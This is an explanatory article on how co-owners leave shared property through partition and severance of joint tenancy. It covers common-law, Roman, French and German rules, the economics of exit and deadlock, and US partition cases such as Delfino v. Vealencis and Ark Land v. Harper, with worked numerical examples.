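# Partition of co-owned property and severance of joint tenancy as exits from shared ownership

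## What do co-owners share, and how can one of them leave?

Co-ownership exists when two or more people own the same thing at the same time. They may have inherited a farm, bought a flat together or added a relative's name to a deed. In legal systems that grew out of English common law, a co-owner who no longer wants the arrangement has two main remedies, partition and severance. Partition ends the sharing, because the owners or a court either divide the property into separate parcels or sell it and divide the money. Severance applies only to joint tenancy, one form of co-ownership, and removes only a surviving owner's right to end up with the whole. Lawyers also call co-owners cotenants; "tenant" here means a person who holds property, whether or not anyone pays rent.

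### Undivided shares

Suppose two siblings, Nora and Paul, own a house worth $400,000 in equal shares, with no mortgage. Each has an undivided share, which means a claim to half the value and a right to use every room, but neither owns a particular part of the property, such as the upstairs or the garden. In *Griswold v. Johnson* (1824), a Connecticut court repeated an old formula for this: "none knoweth his own severalty, and they occupy promiscuously". Severalty is property that one person holds alone.

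Cotenants share the right to use the whole property. According to Tierra Grande (2007), the quarterly of Texas A&M University's Real Estate Center, no cotenant may keep another out of any part, so Nora cannot lock Paul out of the study. Owning a house together also does not make the siblings partners or agents of each other. With narrow exceptions, neither can sign a contract or take on a debt that binds the other.

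Co-owners sometimes owe each other money. If Nora pays a property tax bill of $6,000, she can recover $3,000 from Paul. If they rent the house to someone else, they share the rent. If Nora runs a business from the house, Texas courts let her keep the profits, unless the two agreed to share them or she has shut Paul out and he objects. If she replaces a failing roof, Paul owes half the cost, because the work was necessary and beneficial. If she installs an expensive kitchen that nobody needed and Paul never agreed to, he owes nothing until partition, when she can recover only the value it added to the house, however much she spent. Accounts like these can stay unsettled for years, and they cause much of the bad feeling between co-owners.

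### Three forms of co-ownership

The form of co-ownership determines what happens when one sibling dies. The usual form today is the tenancy in common, in which each owner has a separate fractional share. The shares need not be equal, so Nora could hold 70 percent and Paul 30. Each can sell, give away or mortgage their share without asking the other, and at death it passes by will or to the owner's heirs. If Paul dies and his will leaves everything to his daughter Lena, she takes his half, worth $200,000, and Nora then co-owns the house with her niece. If Paul has three children and leaves no will, Nora may have three new co-owners, each with a sixth of the house.

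Joint tenancy was once the default. In *Grant v. Grant*, a dispute over a house that a mother had shared with her son, McCaffery (2025) wrote for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that courts in the state presumed a deed to two people made them joint tenants until 1812, when the legislature reversed the presumption in favor of tenancy in common. Texas courts also presume a tenancy in common when the deed or will lacks the word "survivorship".

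In a joint tenancy each owner holds the entire property, and there are no fractions. Traditionally the owners must have four things in common, which lawyers call the four unities:

- Unity of time means that the owners' interests begin at the same moment.
- Unity of title means that they all take under the same deed or will.
- Unity of interest means that their interests are of the same kind, length and size.
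- Unity of possession means that each has a right to possess the whole.

The third of these rules out unequal shares. It also prevents a person who holds land only for life from being a joint tenant with someone who owns it outright, according to an older textbook chapter, Chest of Books' *Joint Tenants And Tenants In Common*. A tenancy in common requires only the fourth unity, possession.

People choose joint tenancy for its right of survivorship. If Nora and Paul are joint tenants and Paul dies first, Nora owns the whole $400,000 house, and Lena gets none of it, whatever is in Paul's will. Courts often describe this as automatic inheritance, a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court used in *United States v. Craft* (2002). McCaffery, following a leading property textbook, thought the phrase slightly misleading. Under an old legal fiction, joint tenants count as a single owner, so nothing passes from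 Paul to Nora. His interest ends when he dies and hers continues, so he has no share left to give by will.

The rule is much the same in England and Wales, where the British government's guide *Joint property ownership* states that joint tenants cannot leave their ownership to anyone by will. This benefits many couples, because the survivor gets the house without the delay and cost of probate, the court process for settling an estate. It seems to suit siblings with families of their own less well, because the one who lives longer, more likely the younger, gets the whole house and the other's family inherits no share of it.

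Married couples in about half the US states have a third option, the tenancy by the entirety, according to Alper Law's *Which States Recognize Tenancy by the Entirety?*. It rests on the old idea that husband and wife are one person in law, so Nora and Paul, who are siblings, cannot use it. If Nora held the same house in this form with her husband, the survivor would take everything, as in a joint tenancy, but severance would normally require both spouses' consent or a divorce. Until then, each could block the other from selling or mortgaging the house. In Michigan, whose law was at issue in *Craft*, divorce generally makes the spouses tenants in common with equal shares.

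No one can sever such a tenancy by partition while the marriage lasts, a rule that a New York court restated in *Scarison, Inc. v Paracha*. Not every judge is comfortable with binding unwilling spouses this firmly. In *JH v. CH* (2024), a trial judge in the New York Supreme Court wrote that no-fault divorce and later changes in matrimonial law had badly weakened, if not destroyed, the basis of an older precedent on property of this kind.

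### The ways out

One way for a sibling to leave is to sell. Nora may sell her undivided half to anyone without Paul's permission, and the buyer then replaces her as Paul's co-owner. An outsider is unlikely to pay the full $200,000, because a half share comes with no particular room, only the right to share the house with Paul. Paul is the obvious buyer. If he pays Nora $200,000 for her half, he becomes the sole owner.

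If the siblings are joint tenants, a sale to an outsider also makes the buyer a tenant in common, so neither Paul nor the buyer will inherit from the other by survivorship. *Tierra Grande* notes that an elderly joint tenant cannot improve his family's chances of gaining the whole property by transferring his share to somebody much younger, because the right of survivorship does not pass with the share.

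The co-owners can also agree on a division. To divide land, they exchange deeds, each giving up the undivided share in one part in return for sole ownership of another. The land is divided by value rather than area. *Tierra Grande* describes ten people who own 55 acres, nine of whom sell to a developer. The tenth, who holds a 10 percent interest and wants out, has a claim to a parcel worth 10 percent of the whole, which could be much more or less than 5.5 acres. Nora and Paul could hardly divide a single house this way, but they could agree to sell it together and split the price, which costs far less than a lawsuit.

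If Nora and Paul cannot agree, either can ask a court for partition. In California, a co-owner has partition "as of right unless barred by a valid waiver", according to *Code of Civil Procedure section 872.710*, as printed by Public.Law, so Nora does not have to show that Paul has behaved badly or that she has good reasons for leaving. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 633 (Calderon)*, an analysis of a 2021–22 bill on partition, the court first decides whether the plaintiff has the right to partition. If so, it gives an interim judgment that fixes how much each party owns. The court then divides the property or, if it finds that it cannot do so fairly, orders a sale.

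An ordinary house will likely be sold. If it sells for $400,000, each sibling receives $200,000 before costs. The open accounts can change those amounts. If the kitchen Nora installed added $20,000 to the price, she takes that sum first and they split the remaining $380,000, which leaves her with $210,000 and Paul with $190,000. After that, neither sibling's death affects the other's property, so if Paul dies a year later, Lena inherits whatever remains of his money.

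Partition also applies to property other than land. California lets co-owners seek partition of personal property, meaning movable things and other assets that are not real estate, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 872.210*. New York courts have applied partition to co-operative apartments, whose occupants own shares in the company that owns the building and hold a lease on their unit.

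### Severance as a partial exit

Severance changes a joint tenancy into a tenancy in common. One joint tenant can sever without the others' consent, traditionally by conveying their share to someone else. States disagree about which lesser acts are sufficient. In *Grant*, the Pennsylvania court held that the mother's deed to herself did not sever the joint tenancy.

If Nora severs successfully, little changes in the house at first. She and Paul each hold a half share, each may use every room, and the tax bill is still addressed to both. In the terms of Joshua Williams's treatise on real property, reprinted in Chest of Books' *Of Joint Tenants And Tenants In Common Continued*, the unities of title and interest are gone and only the unity of possession is left. Severance does change what happens when one of them dies. If Paul dies first, his half, worth $200,000, now goes to Lena, whereas before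 the severance Nora would have owned everything. If Nora dies first, her half now goes to whomever she has named in her will instead of to Paul.

With three owners, the effect is more limited. If Nora, Paul and a third sibling, Ida, are joint tenants and Ida sells her share, the buyer holds one third as a tenant in common. Nora and Paul remain joint tenants of the other two thirds. If Paul dies before Nora, she holds the two thirds alone and the buyer still holds one third.

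Whether severance is enough depends on what the siblings are quarrelling about. If Paul's only concern is that his daughter should inherit, severance is enough, and in England and Wales the government charges no fee for changing the form of ownership. If Nora lives in the house and Paul needs his money, severance won't release it. He is still a co-owner with $200,000 tied up in a building he does not use, and he will need a buyer, an agreement or a partition to get it out.

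A judgment of partition severs a joint tenancy, but filing the suit does not, as McCaffery explained, because the person who filed it can still drop it. If Paul sues for partition and dies a week before judgment, the suit ends and Nora owns the whole house. A joint tenant who is old or ill and wants their share to go to someone other than the co-owner therefore has good reason to sever first and then sue for partition.

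## Why does the law let any co-owner force an end to sharing?

Nora can sue for partition without giving a reason because of a rule much older than American law. Roman law gave co-owners an action for dividing common property, the *actio communi dividundo*, and gave heirs a separate action for dividing an inheritance. The judge could assign each owner a part, or assign everything to one of them and order that person to pay the others. Near the end of the third century, the emperors Diocletian and Maximian told a petitioner who owned property with a sister that nobody has to remain in co-ownership or partnership unwillingly, and that the provincial governor would therefore see to the division.

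English law adopted the rule later. Sisters who inherited land together could compel a division at common law, which lawyers explained by the fact that the sisters had not chosen to become co-owners. Joint tenants and tenants in common needed everybody's consent to divide their land until Parliament passed a partition statute in 1539. In the preamble, Parliament complained of co-owners who felled woods and pulled down houses for their own profit. The statute covered people whose interest in the land would pass to their heirs, and a second one in 1540 added those who held for life or for a fixed number of years. Under both, a court could only divide the land, and Parliament did not let English courts order a sale until 1868.

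American states inherited the right to partition with the common law and later wrote it into codes such as California's. England has since weakened it. Under a 1996 statute, a co-owner who wants a sale applies to a court, and the judge weighs factors including why the owners hold the house and the welfare of any children who live there.

France and Germany kept the Roman principle. French lawyers call co-ownership in undivided shares *indivision*. Under article 815 of the Civil Code of 1804, no one could be forced to remain in it, and any co-owner could demand partition despite agreements to the contrary (Criminocorpus, *Le Code civil*, 2023). In 2011 a member of parliament, de Panafieu, asked in *Question écrite n° 102573* whether minority owners could leave without going to court. The justice ministry replied that a judge must order partition once one co-owner asks for it. Section 749 of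 the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, likewise lets each co-owner demand an end to the co-ownership at any time.

### Liberty, deadlock and the anticommons

Part of the case for this right is about personal freedom. Dagan and Heller (2005), in *Conflicts in Property*, call exit, meaning the ability to withdraw from a relationship with other people, "a bedrock liberal value". Someone who can leave can also change their mind about how to live. The argument is strongest for heirs. If Lena inherits her father's half of the house, she becomes her aunt's co-owner without agreeing to it. The argument is weaker for people who bought together, because making a binding promise is also a use of freedom, and the law enforces many such promises.

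The other reason is to prevent waste. Morel (2025), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*, a French parliamentary report on inherited co-ownership, traces the old hostility to *indivision* to an economic belief that co-owners do not look after property well, since each has a reason to leave the work to the others. According to the report, mayors today see buildings decay because a sale normally needs every heir's consent and the heirs have quarrelled, or one of them does nothing or has no known address.

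Michael Heller named this problem the "tragedy of the anticommons" in a 1998 article. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, many people may use a resource and nobody can keep the others out, so they overuse it. In an anticommons, many people can each block the others from using the resource, so it goes unused. Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where street kiosks sold far more than the shops beside them. A shop needed approval from six government agencies before it could sell anything, as Claeys recounts in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Gridlock* (2011).

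Each owner in a tenancy in common may use the whole property, as in a commons, but a sale or mortgage of the whole needs every owner's signature. Suppose 20 cousins own a farm, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a proposed sale. The chance that all of them agree is about 36 percent (0.95^20). With 50 cousins, it is about 8 percent.

Partition gets around this, since one cousin can start the suit and the others can't block the sale. But the more cousins there are, the more likely it is that at least one wants out. If each of the 20 cousins has a 5 percent chance of wanting out in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. The right to partition therefore makes it hard for a large family to be sure of keeping its farm, even if its members could hardly ever agree to sell.

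Claeys is sceptical that co-ownership belongs among Heller's examples. He argues that existing property law already limits each owner's power to exclude, to leave room for others' use, and that it anticipates many of the blockages Heller describes. He also objects that the Moscow agencies never owned anything. He seems right about co-ownership, because a legal system with partition does not leave co-owners in permanent deadlock. But that does not make partition fair, and many families in the United States lost inherited land through it.

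### Dagan and Heller's liberal commons

The best-known attempt to keep the right and limit the damage is an earlier article by the same two scholars, *The liberal commons* (Dagan and Heller, 2001). It defines a liberal commons as an institution that lets a limited group of owners gain the economic and social benefits of cooperating while each member keeps a secure right to exit. The article rejected the choice, common in earlier debate, between two remedies for a badly managed commons. One group of theorists wanted to divide the resource into private holdings. Another had shown that small, close-knit groups can look after a shared resource well if they sharply restrict leaving.

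In their 2005 article, Dagan and Heller concede that exit "threatens the very possibility of trust and reciprocity" among people who share. They respond by surrounding it with other rules, which *The Liberal Commons* sorts into three spheres.

Each co-owner makes certain decisions alone but bears the consequences. An owner who cuts down trees on the shared land must account to the others for the trees' value, and one who pays for an improvement may keep at least some of the gain.

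Under democratic self-governance, the group makes larger decisions with lasting effects together, as when a condominium board votes on a new roof. French law has moved some way in this direction, according to Morel. Since a 2006 reform, owners of two thirds of the shares can decide on ordinary management, such as renewing a flat's lease, and any single owner can take steps to preserve the property.

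Dagan and Heller call the last sphere cooperation-enhancing exit. The owner may leave, but on terms that do less harm to those who stay. They mention rights of first refusal, cooling-off periods and exit taxes. Suppose Paul has found an outsider who will pay $180,000 for his half of the house. With a right of first refusal, he must offer it to Nora at that price first. If she accepts, he gets the same money and she avoids sharing the house with a stranger. A cooling-off period of six months would give her time to arrange a loan and might let Paul calm down. With an exit tax of 5 percent on his $200,000 share, Paul would pay the remaining owners $10,000, so he would leave only if leaving was worth more than that to him.

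Majority rule among co-owners is dangerous for a minority that cannot leave, which is a practical reason, apart from liberty, to keep a right of exit. If two siblings can outvote a third on every question about the house, the third's ability to force a partition gives the other two a reason to treat the third fairly.

The theory's definition of a secure right to exit does not specify how much restraint is too much. For example, it sets no limit between an exit tax of 5 percent, which slows people down, and one of 50 percent, which would keep most of them in for good. Dagan (2019), in *Liberalism and the Commons*, defends the general principle that liberal law should not support forms of common property that undermine exit.

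Dagan and Heller's ideal of co-ownership also differs from the law in force. In *Property and Self-Determination*, a review of a later book by Dagan, Penner (2022) writes that the common law model of co-ownership "is hardly one of sharing". He notes that Dagan and Heller compare other countries' rules favorably with American law, but doubts that even they would say any country fully realizes their ideal.

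### Does easy exit discourage investment?

The main objection to free exit is that people invest less in property they may lose at short notice. Suppose Nora runs a furniture business from the house and is thinking of building a workshop for $30,000. It would earn her $8,000 a year for five years before wearing out, a gain of $10,000, leaving interest aside. If Paul forces a sale after one year, she will have earned $8,000 and can recover perhaps $7,000 for the value the workshop adds to the house, so she loses $15,000. If she thinks the chance of such a sale is above 40 percent, she should not build, even though the workshop would be worth building if the sharing lasted.

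Paul would probably not have put $200,000 into the house if he could never get it out. Although easy exit discourages co-owners from spending on the property, difficult exit discourages people from sharing it at all. A promise from Paul not to seek partition for five years would solve Nora's problem without abolishing the right to it.

Trust is harder to protect, because a co-owner can make money by threatening to leave, even if nobody leaves. If a forced sale would cost Nora $25,000 in moving expenses and lost customers but cost Paul nothing, he can ask for up to $25,000 to drop the suit. Giving Nora the right to buy Paul's share at a fair valuation would remove much of that threat, if she can raise the money.

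Critics of free exit can also point to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) described pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries that their users had managed successfully for generations under rules they made themselves. In *Ostrom and the lawyers*, Rose (2011) discusses how American legal scholars weighed the stability of such arrangements against their own attachment to open markets and fluid change. Ostrom's cases may not carry over well to inherited property, because herders who share a mountain pasture meet every summer and can see who is breaking the rules, while twenty cousins who live in different states may never meet.

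French experience gives some support to both sides. In 1938 lawmakers decided that immediate partition could ruin a working farm, and amended article 815 so that a small farm could stay undivided over a co-owner's objection. A surviving spouse who co-owned the farm and lived there could ask for this, and so could any heir if the dead owner had left minor children. Each extension lasted up to five years, but renewals could continue until the spouse died or the youngest child came of age, so a co-owner could wait decades for their money. By 1961 the exception also covered the family home and business premises.

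Yet the decaying buildings in Morel's report are in a country where any heir can demand partition, so a right to leave is evidently not enough to prevent deadlock if using it is slow and expensive. The objections to free exit have merit, but they mostly concern when and on what terms an owner may leave, and give much less reason to make an unwilling owner stay permanently.

### How far can owners bind themselves?

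Roman jurists had reached a similar position. According to Paulus, whose opinion survives in Justinian's Digest, an agreement never to divide had no force, but an agreement not to divide for a certain time was valid if the delay benefited the property.

American courts similarly enforce an agreement not to partition if it lasts for a reasonable time, and they generally refuse to enforce a deed clause that forbids partition forever. Whether the time is reasonable depends on the agreement's purpose. An agreement to keep a house until the youngest child finishes school, or until the owners pay off a loan, has an obvious end. Even a valid agreement may lapse when its purpose fails. In *Michalski v. Michalski* (1958), a New Jersey appeals court released one spouse from a written agreement that neither would sell without the other's consent, because the couple's circumstances had changed too much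 since they signed it.

Courts have several reasons to distrust permanent waivers. Nora and Paul cannot foresee whether one of them will fall ill, go bankrupt or stop speaking to the other. After a generation or two, their promise would bind people who never made it. A permanent waiver would also make each share very hard to sell, and common-law judges have long disliked arrangements that keep property off the market.

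The French Code originally allowed co-owners to suspend partition for up to five years at a time, with renewal. Article 1873-3, reproduced by French Business Law, now governs these agreements. A fixed term still cannot exceed five years, but the owners can renew it expressly or agree at the start that it will renew automatically unless someone objects. During the term, a co-owner can obtain partition only for a good reason. If the agreement has no fixed term, any co-owner can demand partition at any time, unless the demand is in bad faith or badly timed. Siblings who keep renewing can therefore stay bound for 30 years, but one who wants to leave only has to wait until the current five-year term ends.

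A French judge can also delay partition without the co-owners' agreement. According to a parliamentary report on the 1976 reform, published by the Sénat, the upper house, the delay can last up to two years if immediate partition might reduce the property's value.

German law enforces longer agreements against dissolving co-ownership than French law, which limits their length. Co-owners in Germany may exclude dissolution permanently, but section 749 lets any of them demand it for a compelling reason and voids any agreement that removes this right. The German rule suits people with a long project, though an owner who wants to leave early has to convince a court that their reason is good enough.

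The right to partition does not cover all shared property. American condominium statutes bar the owners from partitioning the stairs, the roof and other common parts while the condominium exists. In France, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the ordinary right does not extend to co-ownership that a court has declared forced and perpetual. A typical example is a passage that gives the only access to two houses. These exceptions are easier to accept than a permanent waiver over a family home, because the owner of a flat or house can still leave by selling it along with the share in the stairs or passage.

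### The French reform of 2026

France has recently tried to make the right easier to use. According to Morel, in most contested partitions the court appoints a notary and a supervising judge. The notary has a year to draft a division, and if the heirs still disagree, the full court decides. The heirs pay the notary, their lawyers and a tax on the partition. Since 2009, owners of two thirds of the shares have been able to ask a court to approve a sale over the others' objection, but the judge can refuse if the sale would harm the minority too much.

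The National Assembly first passed a reform bill on 6 March 2025 (Sénat, *Simplifier la sortie de l'indivision successorale*, 2025). The Senate amended it, and the Assembly adopted the amended text on 26 March 2026. It became Law 2026-248 on 7 April (Lextenso, *Réforme de la sortie de l'indivision*, 2026).

The final text of the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à simplifier la sortie de l'indivision* (2026) drops the original plan to extend to the whole country a rule from some overseas territories that lets a simple majority sell. A judge may now authorize one co-owner alone to sign a sale of the property. The judge who supervises a partition can also settle disputes during the process and order a sale, which should spare some families a return to the full court. A new procedure for owners of two thirds of the shares amends a 2017 law made for Corsica, so it does not change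 the general rule for the rest of France.

Gestion de Fortune's *Sortir enfin de l'indivision* (2026) describes the law as a pragmatic adjustment that leaves the principle of article 815 unchanged. Lextenso's commentary is more critical, concluding that the law alone is plainly not enough to achieve one of its aims, bringing empty homes back into use during a housing shortage.

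## When does a court divide the property, and when does it sell it?

An American co-owner who asks for partition usually gets it, so court disputes are mostly about the method. Lawyers call physical division "partition in kind" and a court-ordered sale "partition by sale." Judges have said since the nineteenth century that they prefer to divide the property, but most legal writers think courts usually order a sale.

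### The course of a partition suit

If Nora sues Paul for partition, she first has to show that they own the house at the same time. If their mother had instead left it to Nora for life and to Paul afterwards, Florida courts would not let either sue the other for partition, according to *What is Partition of Real Property?*, a guide by the law firm Shutts, because their rights would follow one another.

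Next, the court decides how much each co-owner owns, and the deed often settles this. In *Gallagher v. Townsend* (2019), the Wyoming Supreme Court held that joint tenants were each entitled to half the sale proceeds, although one had bought the property with his own money. According to a summary from Harvard Law School, the court could still adjust the amounts because one owner had paid more of the property taxes. Someone who pays for a house and puts a friend's name on the deed as joint tenant has therefore probably given the friend half of it.

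A co-owner's share can also be very small. Zigadto's *Property Law Appellate Court Opinion* summarizes *Zealand v. Balber*, in which a Connecticut court upheld a finding that one co-owner had only a minimal interest. The other owner kept the property and paid $25,000 for it.

The court then chooses between division and sale. Many judges appoint commissioners, who inspect the land, hear evidence and report on whether and how to divide it. In *Green v. Green* (2022), a Delaware case about a family farm, the commissioners proposed four lots of about 21.6 acres each. Their attached survey gave the lots nearly equal road frontage, which matters because a lot that is hard to reach is worth less.

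A court dividing property, like co-owners dividing it by agreement, gives more weight to value than to acreage. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox*, a Vermont dispute between brothers, the parties accepted an appraisal of $300,000 for the homestead and its two acres and $247,500 for 165 acres of forest. The judge was willing to consider which parts each brother wanted, but treated dividing the value accurately as the main duty.

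Some courts try hard to divide property rather than sell it. In a recommendation published by Delaware Courts (2021), a judicial officer proposed demolishing the main building on a family property and splitting the land into two equal lots. One lot would go to a trust and the other to two siblings, who would remain co-owners.

Parcels are rarely exactly equal in value, so a payment called owelty makes up the difference. In a case that reached the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2018), the trial judge gave one lot to the Lowres and a less valuable one to their co-owner, Leombruno. The appraised values, after subtracting a mortgage, differed by $420,000, so the judge ordered the Lowres to pay $210,000. Half the difference is enough to equalize the shares because each dollar paid narrows the gap by two dollars.

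Before a sale, a court may give the owners a chance to buy each other out. In the Vermont case *Craig Wich v. Laura Corcoran*, a dispute over a house on 65 acres, the judge gave Corcoran the first chance. If she could not buy Wich out, he would have 90 days to find the money to buy her out. The court would hold a hearing on how to sell only if both failed. Kuperman (2011), in *Cutting the Baby in Half*, counts at least fifteen states where courts practise partition by allotment, in which one owner receives the whole property and pays the others for their shares.

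If nobody buys, a court officer sells the property, often at auction, and the court may have to approve the result. In a Delaware case about a house and two apartments, the judicial officer set aside a sale eleven days after it took place and ordered another. The cost of the second sale came out of one owner's share, according to an opinion published by Delaware Courts.

The last step is the accounting. Suppose the sale of the siblings' house leaves $400,000 after the mortgage and the costs of the suit, and Nora has paid $30,000 for taxes, insurance and necessary repairs, with no help from Paul. Paul owes her his half, $15,000, so she receives $215,000 and he receives $185,000.

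Rent changes the figures too. If Nora had also collected $12,000 from a lodger and kept it, she would owe Paul $6,000, leaving her with $209,000 and him with $191,000. A court can make the same adjustments after dividing land, but the co-owner who owes money must then pay it from other funds because there are no sale proceeds.

### The preference for division

Before English courts could order a sale, division sometimes had absurd results. In *Turner v. Morgan* (1803), an English court upheld a division of a house that gave one owner all the chimneys and fireplaces, the only staircase and the conveniences in the yard. Kuperman explains that American legislatures allowed sales because of such cases and because more people were living in towns.

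Connecticut gave co-owners a statutory right to physical division in 1720 and gave its courts the power to sell in 1844 (Healey, 1980, *Delfino v. Vealencis*). In 1874 the state's judges called the sale of someone's property without their consent "an extreme exercise of power warranted only in clear cases".

One reason given for dividing land instead of selling it is that money may not replace it, because an owner who wants a particular farm cannot buy another exactly like it, even at a fair price. Davis (2004), in *Ark Land Company v. Rhonda Gail Harper*, added that a sale can be harsh on an owner who opposes it, while division leaves every owner with land and forces nobody to sell.

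States use different tests for departing from this preference. Some allow a sale only if division would cause "great prejudice" or "manifest injury" to an owner. In Connecticut, the person who wants a sale has to prove that the land's physical features make division impracticable or unfair and that a sale would better serve the owners. West Virginia also requires proof that the sale will not prejudice those who oppose it.

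A few states favor sale instead. Iowa courts order a sale unless an owner asks for division, and Kentucky courts have presumed that a town lot cannot usefully be divided. In *FTR Farms v. Rist Farms* (2020), the Nebraska Supreme Court preferred a sale if the whole would sell for more than the separate parcels, even if an owner objected for sentimental reasons, according to Harvard Law School. States that have adopted the Uniform Act apply a separate test to inherited family land.

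### Why courts usually sell

According to a 1952 property treatise that Kuperman cites, courts ordered sales in the great majority of partition cases, which usually involved a single parcel with a building on it. Later writers have mostly agreed. They rely largely on reading cases and on each other, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but there are good reasons to believe them.

Legislatures wrote the preference for physical division for a mostly agricultural country, but many disputes are now about houses. Orloff's *Breaking up is hard to do* gives the single-family home as the obvious example of property that Massachusetts courts cannot practically divide. If a court split Nora and Paul's house down the middle, one of them would have no kitchen.

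Land is also harder to divide when it has many owners. Two siblings who share 60 acres equally can take 30 each, but 20 cousins would get only three each, and the surveyor would have to find a way for all 20 to reach a road. If the shares are unequal, some parcels might be too small to build on.

Market value is also easier to prove than attachment. An appraiser can testify that a farm would sell for $600,000 whole and $520,000 in pieces, but no one can put a dollar figure on what it means to a family. If a judge treats that $80,000 difference as enough to show division is unfair, many owners who want to keep their land will lose their case.

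Trial judges have much discretion even when a court has firmly stated a preference for division. Five years after *Delfino*, in *Borzencki v. Estate of Stakum* (1985), the Supreme Court of Connecticut upheld the sale of 105 acres, although one side argued that the land could be divided.

### The garbage business in *Delfino*

Angelo and William Delfino owned 68.75 percent of a 20.5-acre property in Bristol, Connecticut, and Helen Vealencis owned the other 31.25 percent. She lived in a house at the western end and ran a garbage removal business there, which her family had done since the 1920s. She kept trucks and dumpsters on the land but no garbage. One of the Delfinos was a residential developer, and the two planned to turn the property into 45 building lots.

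The Delfinos asked for a sale and Vealencis asked for a division. The trial judge ordered a sale because Vealencis's business might make the housing lots harder to sell or lower their price. If she kept the acre around her house, the developers would lose three lots and have to reroute a planned road through a fourth. The judge also thought that the business broke zoning rules and that the city would probably reject a housing plan beside it.

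The Connecticut Supreme Court reversed the order. Healey first asked whether the land could be physically divided. It was roughly rectangular, two roads bordered it and a third gave access, the only house was at one end, and the dispute among the owners had only two sides. A practical division was therefore clearly possible.

Little evidence supported the forecasts about the city. Neither side had put the zoning rules into evidence, and Bristol had licensed the business every year. Healey accepted that the worries about prices, lost lots and the road might have some validity. But the trial judge had looked mainly at the Delfinos' profits and had not given enough weight to how a sale would take away Vealencis's home and perhaps her livelihood.

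This seems right on the evidence. The planned development would have lost perhaps four of its 45 lots, and the lots nearest the dumpsters would have sold for somewhat less. A sale would have removed Vealencis from her home and workplace, and nobody had shown that she could outbid a developer for the property.

The court ordered a division but did not draw the boundary. It expressed no opinion on whether one acre matched Vealencis's share, which would have been about 6.4 acres if every acre were worth the same. In a footnote, Healey explained that a court can use owelty if the parcels are unequal. Suppose the divided property was worth $800,000 and her share was $250,000. If her house and acre were worth $100,000, the Delfinos would owe her $150,000 in land or money. If she instead took a parcel worth $270,000, she would owe them $20,000.

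Owelty can also compensate for some of the harm from the business. If the dumpsters make the neighboring lots less valuable, an appraiser can value the Delfinos' parcel with the dumpsters there. Vealencis then keeps her home but has to pay the Delfinos for part of the loss.

### Coal and the family farmhouse in *Ark Land*

The sums at stake were larger in *Ark Land v. Harper*. The Caudill family had owned about 75 acres in Lincoln County, West Virginia, for nearly a century. The land had a farmhouse from around 1920, some small barns and a garden. In 2001, the company Ark Land bought a 67.5 percent interest from several relatives because it wanted to surface-mine coal there. The remaining heirs refused to sell, and by October the company had sued for partition by sale.

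Three commissioners reported that the land could not conveniently be divided. The heirs' expert, a mining engineer, disagreed, testifying that there was no coal around the farmhouse, so the heirs could have the house while Ark Land took all the coal. The company's experts replied that this would add several million dollars to the cost of mining. The trial judge ordered a sale, reasoning that everyone would gain financially. While the heirs appealed, Ark Land bought the property for $500,000.

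The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals reversed and ordered the land divided along the lines the engineer had proposed. Davis held that if an owner opposes a sale, a court may consider, besides economic value, long ownership together with sentimental attachment. These two factors should ordinarily decide the case if the land can be divided, even at "some economic inconvenience" to the side that wants to sell.

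Ark Land had relied on an older West Virginia test based on whether division would make any share worth materially less. Davis answered that the test predated a 1931 amendment to the statute, which added the requirement that a sale not prejudice the other owners.

Davis also thought the company's evidence of higher value was self-serving. A business usually buys land because it expects to make money from it, so it can nearly always show that its own plans make the land more valuable. If that were enough, a company could buy one cousin's share of any farm and force out the other owners.

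This is a good reason to distrust someone who buys a share in order to sue. It is less convincing when applied to the coal, because the coal was under the land before Ark Land arrived and would have been valuable to other mining companies too.

Still, the sale price gives the heirs a stronger case than the trial judge recognized. Their 32.5 percent of $500,000 came to $162,500, and the rest would have gone back to Ark Land as the majority owner. If dividing the land would have added millions to the company's costs, Ark Land would have avoided those costs by paying the heirs a small fraction of that amount.

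Maynard (2004), in *Ark Land Company v. Rhonda Gail Harper*, agreed with the new rule but dissented from its use in this case. None of the heirs had lived in the farmhouse for years, they used it mostly on weekends, and most of the family had already sold their shares. Maynard suspected that the majority would have allowed the sale if the land had been needed for a highway, and predicted that miners would lose their jobs.

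Other cases are easier. In *Eli v. Eli* (1997), which Davis cited, the South Dakota Supreme Court refused to order the sale of a farm of over 100 acres that had been in one family for almost a century. Division would have lowered the price by $50 to $100 an acre. A judge can reach that result by giving family history modest weight, whereas the result in *Ark Land* requires giving it a great deal.

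*Ark Land* did not make West Virginia's law easy to apply. In *Renner v. Bonner*, a later case in the same court, Ketchum (2011) complained that the partition statute was very confusing and that the court's own decisions had done little to help.

### Scale against attachment

Miceli and Sirmans (2000), in *Partition of Real Estate; or, Breaking Up Is (Not) Hard to Do*, start from the aim of maximizing the land's total value to its owners. Division can destroy economies of scale, meaning the extra value that land has in one piece. A forced sale destroys any value that unwilling owners put on their land above its market price, which economists call subjective value. By that standard, a court should divide the land if a sale would destroy more value than division would.

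Suppose Nora and Paul also own a field that would sell for $300,000 whole or $130,000 for each half. Dividing it would lose $40,000 of market value. Paul only wants money, but Nora values her half at $70,000 above its market price because she has kept horses there since she was a child. That $70,000 is more than the $40,000 loss, so the court should divide the field.

| What happens | Nora has | Paul has | Total |
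|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Division into equal halves | $200,000 | $130,000 | $330,000 |
| Sale to an outsider | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Nora buys Paul's half for $150,000 | $220,000 | $150,000 | $370,000 |

Dividing the field leaves Nora and Paul $30,000 better off in total than selling it to an outsider, but Paul alone ends up $20,000 worse off. Ordinary owelty does not help him, because the two halves have the same market price. Nora could pay him $20,000 and still be $30,000 better off than if an outsider had bought the field.

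The best result is for Nora to buy Paul out, since the field then stays whole and she stays on it. The scholars Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky favor sale in every case because an owner who is attached to the land can then bid for it.

Chang and Fennell (2014) reply in *Partition and Revelation* that this often fails in practice. American courts require the winning bidder to pay in cash, and a bank will lend against what the land would sell for, which may be far less than it is worth to Nora. Several relatives may each love a different part of a farm but be unable to organize a joint bid. If Nora can't raise $150,000, division is the best remaining result.

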